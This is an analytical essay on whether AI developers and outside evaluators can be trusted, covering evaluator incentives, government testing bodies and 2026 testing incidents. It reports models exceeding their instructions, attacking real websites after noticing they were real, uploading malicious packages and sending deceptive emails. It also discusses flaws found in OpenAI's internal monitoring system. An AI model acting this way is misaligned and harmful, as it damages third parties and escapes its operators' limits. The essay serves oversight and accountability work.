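The best evidence for trusting companies is OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders had little chance of learning before the launch that the model exceeded its instructions, yet OpenAI gave up releasing a new flagship. The decision probably also suited its customers, since businesses do not want an agent that strays beyond its task. It would be useful to know whether Kolter's committee or OpenAI's managers made the decision. If the committee did, the Foundation has more real control than Weissman thinks, but if the managers did, the episode shows their judgement and leaves the committee untested.

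Neither company has published an estimate of what the pauses cost. For a rough idea, take Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which was 47% higher than in the second. Suppose that all of this growth depended on new models, and that a pause of w weeks set the whole growth curve back by w weeks. A quarter has 13 weeks, so the share of revenue lost would be

1 − 1.47^(−w/13)

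A two-week pause would then cost about 6%, or $1 billion a quarter, until the company caught up. A six-week delay, which Anthropic has accepted for one training run, would cost about 16%, or $2.8 billion. Unless customers leave for a rival and stay there, the true figures are probably lower, because the older models keep selling. Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, but thezvi blames unpopular models and the way one of them retained customers' data.

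Anthropic can afford losses of that size. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from its share sale. But it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing quickly to pay for it. It could pause for several weeks under such a plan, but not for several years.

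All the pauses with a publicly known end were short. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that by mid-November OpenAI had arranged for METR, a non-profit evaluator, to study its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This suggests that large-scale training had resumed or soon would. The August pauses also overlapped, so neither company fell far behind the other by stopping. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a company would stop for long while its main rival carried on.

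On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That sounds like the unconditional pledge Anthropic dropped in February. The registration statement was more guarded. thezvi interprets it to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Investors can sue over a misleading registration statement, so it is probably the better guide to what Anthropic will do. Amodei's support for a government power to block training and releases is also consistent with the statement, because that power would bind Anthropic's rivals too.

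## Whether an evaluator can be independent of the company it examines

Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators helps the public only if those evaluators can report bad news about Anthropic. A developer can influence an outside evaluator in four ways. It may pay the evaluator's fee, and it decides which models, records and employees the evaluator sees. It can insist on a secrecy agreement that limits what the evaluator publishes, and it can later hire the evaluator's staff or buy the organisation. An evaluator that refuses the fee is still exposed to the other three.

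### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires plants that could pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year, and under the normal rules each plant chooses its auditor and pays the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years on 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery kept about half of the plants under the normal rules. The others got a new arrangement with three parts:

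1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant had no say in the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers went back to the plants and repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the normal rules, auditors mostly reported what the plants wanted, and their readings bunched just below the legal limit. They reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while the researchers measured 59% over it. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because Gujarat's regulator can close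 a plant and mostly reserves its heaviest penalties for extreme pollution.

Many auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they were more honest where the fund paid them. The improvement therefore came from better incentives rather than better auditors. This is the part of the result most likely to apply to AI.

Other parts of the Gujarat trial apply less well to AI. An engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again, but evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. Gujarat had enough auditors to make random assignment worthwhile, whereas only a few organisations can test frontier models. Gujarat also had a regulator that could act on the findings. Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked at the same time, so the trial does not show whether ending payment by the audited company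 would work on its own.

Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron is a warning from financial auditing. The firm approved Enron's accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001, while earning more from it for consulting than for auditing.

A rough calculation shows why several changes may be necessary. Suppose that reporting a serious problem raises the chance of losing the client by q. Losing the client costs the evaluator F in future fees and A in future access, which matters even to a non-profit because it cannot do its work without access. If the evaluator softens the report instead, somebody exposes this with probability d, at a cost to the evaluator of R. The evaluator then has a reason to soften the report when

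q · (F + A) > d · R

In the table, every number is invented: F is $2 million, A is $3 million and R is $10 million.

| Arrangement | q | d | Cost of honesty | Cost of softening | Better choice for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays, nobody checks | 50% | 5% | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | Soften |
| No fee, nobody checks | 50% | 5% | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | Soften |
| Developer pays, back-checks | 50% | 20% | $2.5 million | $2 million | Soften |
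| No fee, back-checks | 50% | 20% | $1.5 million | $2 million | Report honestly |
| Assigned evaluator the developer cannot exclude | 0% | 5% | $0 | $0.5 million | Report honestly |

With these numbers, neither refusing the fee nor adding back-checks is enough alone. The formula leaves out that many evaluators also care about the truth for its own sake, but a system for checking companies should not depend on that motive.

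### Who pays for AI evaluations

METR has gone furthest in refusing money. It accepts no compensation for its work with developers, according to its *Featured Research*, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. It also took no payment for examining how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face in July. However, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 at list prices. Transluce, another evaluator, and Redwood Research, which worked with METR on that investigation, are also non-profits.

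Apollo Research, a public benefit corporation that specialises in testing whether models deceive people, has had customers in both government and industry. It says it was contracted to develop deception tests for UK AISI, and that it attacked OpenAI's fine-tuning service to find weaknesses before the service was released.

Other evaluators are ordinary businesses. Vals AI, a start-up in San Francisco, ranks models on legal and financial work. Goodfire sells tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Irregular, in Tel Aviv, runs simulated cyberattacks for the largest developers and then recommends safeguards to them. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, Irregular has raised about $80 million from venture capital firms including Sequoia. Investors valued it at $450 million in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup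 israelian, în centrul incidentelor* (2026), a Romanian account of a CNBC story.

Investors who paid that much expect growth, and a company that tests frontier models has very few possible customers. If Irregular had four clients of equal size, losing one would cost it a quarter of its revenue. An accounting firm with thousands of clients risks much less of its revenue by annoying one of them.

Payment does more damage when a secrecy agreement hides it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test models. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time OpenAI launched its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who might see them, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*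 (2025). OpenAI had access to the problems and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI sensibly kept back a separate set of problems to check OpenAI's results, but readers who did not know about the funding could not judge whether this precaution was enough.

The fourth tie, future employment, can involve much larger sums than fees do. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. Mowshowitz treats the refusal as evidence about Goodfire's motives, and it does suggest that Goodfire's owners are not simply looking for a buyer. But Goodfire now examines OpenAI's models, and its shareholders know what OpenAI was once willing to pay.

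### The Irregular incidents

Irregular's tests gave models a fictional company to attack and told them they were in a safe, closed environment. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that some of these environments were connected to the internet. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had broken into real systems during Irregular's tests.

Some of the mistakes were mundane, such as giving a made-up company the same name as a real website. In one exercise, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real website and reached a production database with several hundred rows of data, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's disclosure. All four runs came across evidence that the target was real and carried on. OpenAI's model also attacked a website with the same name as its fictional target. In another Anthropic incident,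 Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic, a client of the evaluator Irregular, noticed the problem before Irregular did. It found signs of internet access when it reviewed its own records and told Irregular a few days later. Irregular then alerted the other developers. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that all four companies knew by late July but disclosed the incidents separately. Anthropic went public at the end of July, OpenAI and Meta in early August, and Google about seven weeks after Anthropic.

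Irregular could have told the public sooner that more developers were involved. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that the company had declined to say whether they were, because its investigation was still going on. Irregular published an account of the failure a week later but did not give the total number of real-world attacks. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, called that account heavy on "marketing spin" and thought its ambiguous wording made several break-ins sound like one.

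The profit motive probably did not cause the faulty configuration. Irregular had nothing to gain from letting a client's model attack third parties, and the incidents embarrassed its clients. Organisations with other incentives have made similar mistakes. OpenAI lost control of its agents in its own test, and UK AISI, which has no customers, has also had test incidents.

Irregular's small size is a more plausible cause, though the evidence is thin. Its 35 to 45 employees, depending on the source, run tests lasting days or weeks for several of the world's richest companies. A team that small may not have anyone free to check a colleague's network settings. But Anthropic attributed its incidents to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular about internet access, and such misunderstandings also happen between large organisations. The clients had far more staff and could have checked the connection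 themselves.

One fault affected four rivals because they shared an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator has a 5% chance of making such a mistake in a year. If four developers each use a different evaluator and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one developer is affected is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, but the chance that all four are affected is less than one in 100,000. If they share one evaluator, and every mistake affects all its clients, both chances are 5%. The expected number of affected developers is 0.2 a year in either case, but sharing an evaluator makes incidents rarer and means that each one affects all four developers.

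Sharing one evaluator also has an advantage. Once Anthropic had found the fault, Irregular knew which other companies to warn. With four separate evaluators, three might have gone on making the same mistake. The best response is probably to make developers check an evaluator's environment before they put a dangerous model into it, whoever owns the evaluator.

Profit is a better explanation for the silence afterwards, because a firm that discloses its clients' accidents will lose clients. But non-profit evaluators also keep developers' secrets, because their access depends on it. METR also works with competing developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and Irregular's tests affected the same four companies.

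### Unpaid evaluators at OpenAI

Three arrangements at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how much influence a developer keeps even when it does not pay the evaluator. In June, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard secrecy agreement. METR (2026) states at the top of its results that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. This disclosure helps, but readers still cannot know what METR might have written without the approval requirement.

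In the Hugging Face investigation, which came next, three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent six days on OpenAI's premises between the end of July and the middle of August. OpenAI set the period they could examine and the seven questions they would answer, and it could redact anything that was not already public. They could describe the terms of their work, and the first page included a statement on whether important information was missing. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, though their private report to the company contained more than 100.

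The evaluators also depended on OpenAI for tools. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they used AI agents. These ran mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. One agent described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. METR found no evidence that the agent had done this deliberately. But free credits for a developer's own models may lead an evaluator to use those models even when a rival's would be a safer choice.

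In an unusually frank footnote, METR explained that it relies on good working relationships with companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future accidents. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stood by its substantive conclusions. This is the best direct evidence that access can influence an evaluator that takes no payment, though it doesn't show whether any important conclusion changed.

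In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter refused to call it independent because OpenAI could edit the text and decline to invite METR back. Another pointed out that OpenAI had brought the investigators back twice when they needed more data. Both are right about the facts. OpenAI cooperated more than it had to, but it could have stopped at any time.

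At almost the same time, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has since patched. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), both researchers were escorted on site by OpenAI staff and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and this time the evaluators had no independent right to tell readers what kind of material was missing.

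A company has good reason to keep details of its security system's weaknesses private, at least until it has fixed them. But METR and Redwood have not verified OpenAI's fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's word that they work. A short follow-up visit would let METR and Redwood tell the public whether the fixes work without revealing anything dangerous.

### "Employee-like access"

In September Anthropic pledged to give independent embedded evaluators the same level of access as its employees. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are more limited.

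| Term | METR and Redwood pilot, July to August | Apollo's agreement, November |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | One researcher from each, for three weeks | A team of six, for four months |
| Access | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove sensitive information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
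| Disclosing redactions | Not without OpenAI's agreement | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| Publication | A broad summary | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limits |

The agreement with Apollo improves on the pilot. It involves six people for four months, roughly 17 times as much working time as the pilot, and OpenAI has promised in writing not to remove a finding merely because it looks bad. However, OpenAI may still treat the evidence behind an unfavourable conclusion as confidential. Apollo could then publish the conclusion and say that the supporting evidence is missing, but readers would have to take the conclusion on trust.

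The rules on conversations with employees are much stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Requiring confirmation gives OpenAI some protection against rumours and honest mistakes, and a published refusal would attract attention. But asking for confirmation could reveal to OpenAI who had talked, and engineers who realise this may say nothing.

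Apollo's team can also talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, argues that employees help evaluators find what they would otherwise overlook, but she thinks only two of the four organisations can really talk to employees at all. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

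The other three organisations have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He is glad OpenAI is getting the help, but a firm that helps a developer improve its training is not well placed to judge the result.

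OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that OpenAI has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which are less extensive than what Altman promised.

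Critics are right that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. An employee with no Slack account and a list of approved colleagues would struggle to do an ordinary job. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable, but he also welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible. Progress is better judged against June, when OpenAI's communications staff had to approve METR's text.

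Developers are cautious partly because there are few evaluators. They worry that an evaluator's staff could take trade secrets to rivals, and METR works with most of their rivals. An evaluator that worked for only one developer would worry that developer less, but would depend on it completely.

Anthropic worked with outside evaluators before it made its pledge. METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring system in March 2026, four months before the similar exercise at OpenAI. METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report. It published its review of the section on models that act against their developer's wishes in October, and its review of the section on the automation of AI research in November. In such a review, Anthropic chooses the claims and METR judges them, so METR works more like the referee of a scientific paper than an embedded evaluator. A referee can catch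 a bad argument but usually sees only what the author included. Embedded access is valuable mainly because it would let evaluators look for problems the company had left out.

### Levies, random assignment and public money

Anthropic's legislative proposal in June already included a common industry fund and random assignment, the two main parts of the Gujarat reform. A fund would be cheap for the companies. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised about $17 million, enough to pay for model use in about 40 investigations like METR's. Evaluators could then buy computing from any developer instead of accepting credits from the one they were examining. The levy would have to be compulsory, because a company that could stop paying after a bad report would still have power over the fund.

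Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators, especially since they specialise. Goodfire's interpretability researchers should not be assigned by lottery to run a simulated cyberattack, so some jobs may have only one or two suitable evaluators. Developers also could no longer refuse an evaluator they did not trust with their secrets. In return, they might reasonably ask for strict penalties for leaks, which would be better than a right to edit the findings.

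Governments could pay instead, as UK AISI did when it hired Apollo to develop deception tests. Public payment moves control over fees from the developer to a ministry, which might want a favourable report on a company it depends on or has invested in. The safest arrangement would give the evaluator other sources of income and let it publish without the ministry's approval.

The back-checks from Gujarat deserve more attention. A second organisation could similarly repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, which would catch both leniency and carelessness. Developers would have to keep the tested models. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model most involved and barred its own researchers from using it, so METR could not question it and nobody could repeat the tests later. Keeping a dangerous model involves some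 risk of theft, but storing a copy offline for qualified investigators would be a reasonable compromise.

None of these reforms would do much about the prospect that a developer will later buy an evaluator or hire its staff. At $17 million a quarter, a fund would need more than 70 years to match what OpenAI reportedly considered paying for Goodfire. The simplest remedy is to bar a developer, for a year or two after an evaluation, from buying the evaluator or hiring its senior staff. Evaluators would dislike this because the prospect of a sale or a better-paid job helps them attract investors and staff. The fund might therefore have to pay them more.

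Reforming payment also leaves the developer in control of access. The LessWrong commenter who rejected METR's report as not independent wanted AI incidents to be investigated by something like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. An airline cannot decide whether the Board's investigators come, which dates they may look at or what they conclude. If Congress gave investigators of serious AI incidents similar rights, METR would not have to worry that a harsh report might keep it out of the next investigation.

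## Whether government evaluators do better

Unlike air-crash investigators, most governments that test frontier models still need the developer's permission. They do have some advantages over private testers such as METR and Irregular, most importantly secret knowledge. Government weapons scientists know which steps in making a nerve agent have caused real programmes to fail, and intelligence agencies know what foreign hackers can already do. A private tester can check whether a model's chemistry is correct, but often can't tell whether the answer solves one of those steps.

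Government staff can make that comparison and keep it secret, under laws that make leaks punishable by prison. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and NIST notes that specialists from other agencies can take part. CAISI also tests models without their safeguards, but this is less distinctive because Irregular has tested OpenAI's models with reduced safeguards.

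Public evaluators also don't need the developer's fees. They still need access, and they depend on politicians who set their budgets and can dismiss their directors.

### CAISI's agreements and the classified review

OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in August 2024 with CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. The agreements let it test new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. Meta was not among the five developers.

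CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released, but that count doesn't show how often a test changed a model or delayed a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but outsiders can't confirm that.

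On 2 June 2026 President Trump created a second kind of review by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order tells security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the main US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government can choose together. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance.

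Only cyber abilities count towards the threshold, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The 30-day period is also short compared with the four months OpenAI has given Apollo for its evaluation, although Apollo is studying different questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss dangers if major developers decline to join, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is not enough. The order also provides no new money.

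The White House finished the detailed framework by early August and planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. We know that OpenAI submitted Astra because Sam Altman said so, and he called the process "productive".

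The need to keep test questions secret doesn't justify hiding the rules of the process or the names of participating companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

### Who can compel access

Of the three main government testing bodies, only the EU AI Office can legally force a developer to open a model for testing.

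| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None | None of its own, though its findings reach regulators | Can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Can it compel access? | No | No | Yes, backed by fines |
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
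| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's | Commission staff, plus outside experts it may appoint |

The British budget figure is an estimate. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies about $80 million. Transformer also counts the loan, which brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million this year, and puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times that.

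Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

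These powers became enforceable only in August 2026, and they don't include a right to test every model before release. They apply to models offered in the EU, so an internal model like the one that helped break into Hugging Face would probably fall outside them until its developer brought it to market.

UK AISI has gained influence without such powers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers have a reason to cooperate because it finds real flaws for them at no charge. But their cooperation is voluntary, so the arrangement is weakest when UK AISI is likely to find something that would stop a profitable launch.

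### CAISI's public reports

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. The article, which the Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources. The sources also said that CAISI was still testing models internally and that the White House had made it take down the May announcement of its new agreements.

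Later reporting supports the main claim. Transformer also reported the halt in July, Congress began asking about it in August, and in November the Associated Press wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

The halt was not complete. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI worked with the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, in October on ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get round their operators' controls. None of these publications assessed an American company's newest model.

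One possible explanation is national bias. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in NIST's press release that the report was "clear that American AI dominates". NIST says CAISI's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A more innocent explanation is that anyone can download an open Chinese model and publish what they find, whereas evaluators who test an unreleased American model promise confidentiality.

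The GLM-5.2 report itself doesn't read like propaganda, since it includes a result unflattering to the United States. CAISI judged the model significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, but similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. That puts an openly downloadable model only about four months behind a leading American one.

CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its technical work. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in.

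In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. By November CAISI still had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Some people think this could bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry, but nobody has produced an example of an altered result.

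A government can also ignore a competent evaluator. CAISI seems to have had little influence on the government's most drastic decision about a model, the export directive of June 2026 that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's model only days earlier, but Transformer's account attributes the decision to a struggle between senior officials and business leaders, in which the test results mattered little.

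A small change to the previous section's formula shows how political pressure affects an evaluator. A public body earns no fee, so F is zero. Suppose that politicians respond to an unwelcome report, with probability m, by taking away a budget of B. The evaluator then has a reason to soften the report when

q · A + m · B > d · R

As before, A is $3 million and R is $10 million. Let B be $10 million, CAISI's yearly budget. The probabilities are invented.

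| Arrangement | q | m | d | Cost of honesty | Cost of softening | Better choice for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access, secret reports | 50% | 10% | 5% | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | Soften |
| Compulsory access, secret reports | 0% | 10% | 5% | $1 million | $0.5 million | Soften |
| Compulsory access, public reports | 0% | 10% | 20% | $1 million | $2 million | Report honestly |
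| Compulsory access, secret reports, protected budget | 0% | 0% | 5% | $0 | $0.5 million | Report honestly |

A legal right of access removes the developer's influence over a government evaluator, but politicians can still influence it. The evaluator also needs either a protected budget or readers who can tell when it has softened a finding.

### UK AISI's tests of July 2026

UK AISI is better funded and more stable than CAISI, so its mistakes are better evidence of what even a well-resourced public evaluator can get wrong. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It had not told the models to stay off the internet.

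The models took 19 actions to try to compromise real people and organisations, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. They created false identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. UK AISI traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so the higher count doesn't prove that Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model. Its researchers were also unsure when the models understood they were acting in the real world, or how far the models believed the scenario was fictional.

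Public ownership did not prevent the accident. UK AISI chose to give the models internet access, whereas Irregular and its clients had misunderstood each other about it. There is a case for UK AISI's choice, because evaluators can't observe how a model behaves online if it is cut off from the internet. But UK AISI relied too much on the models staying on task. It is now adding two precautions it could have taken before the tests: controls on when models can go online, and live monitoring to block an agent before it reaches outside systems.

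UK AISI handled the aftermath better than Irregular did. In early August it disclosed how many actions the models had taken, which models were responsible and how it had set up the tests. It named Anthropic and OpenAI even though it also needs their goodwill. It also worked with GitHub, the code-sharing website where much of this happened, to remove what the models had left behind and warn the users the models had contacted. Irregular was still declining to say whether more developers were involved.

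### Scale AI's work for CAISI

CAISI has too little money to build every test itself, so it relies partly on private companies. In February 2025 it chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. The two would develop the evaluation criteria together. A developer could have its model tested once and then decide whether to share the results with government institutes, so it could withhold bad results even from CAISI.

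Scale mainly sells training data to AI companies and helps other businesses manage their models. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The Defense Department had also hired Scale in 2024 to devise a way of testing language models. Scale therefore has commercial ties both to the companies that build models and to the government that tests them.

The first benchmark from the partnership was DualChem, the set of chemistry questions released in October 2026. The government chose the subject. Scale found that the models answered about half the questions accurately and the best answered about 67%. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the government must analyse such results and make the policy decisions. He also said Scale could easily build similar tests in any field the government cares about.

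This leaves the final decision with public officials, but they may not know enough to question the test. Suppose some DualChem questions happened to resemble training data that Scale had sold to one developer. That developer's model would look better at chemistry than it was, and CAISI would need its own experts to notice. Outsiders cannot check the secret questions, so CAISI largely has to trust Scale to keep its testing and training-data businesses apart.

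CAISI could reduce this risk by working with several partners and repeating some of their tests itself. It already has a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, according to NIST. In the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, Mingyan Liu suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards and assessments under the executive order. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff.

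However, the Defense Department, which would designate these centres, also wants to use the models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A centre that depends on the Defense Department might be reluctant to delay a model its sponsor was waiting for. Still, that conflict is less direct than Scale's, and government agencies would make the final decision.

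### What Congress could change

Defenders of public evaluation reply that politicians chose the secrecy, the voluntary access and the small budgets, and that a law could change all three. The EU has already made access compulsory, and Britain has funded its institute much better. Even in the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards. That agency can buy its cars from a dealer. An AI evaluator can likewise buy access to a released model, but it needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to test an unreleased one.

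American lawmakers have taken only small steps. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules currently allow. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every two and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorise $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI receives, and put CAISI in charge of licensing private auditors. As Transformer describes them, neither bill would require developers to follow an evaluator's recommendations.

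Some lawmakers have also considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote economic growth, and into another department such as Energy, State or Defense. This would change the pressure on CAISI but not remove it, because the Defense Department is a customer of the AI companies and the State Department might want a favourable finding for an ally. Requiring CAISI by law to publish at least a summary of every assessment would probably do more for its independence than moving it.

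More money and legal power would not immediately produce better tests. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. Checking whether an agent booked the right flight, for example, can miss a serious mistake it made while booking it. CAISI does have people who could work on this. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, and the publication Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

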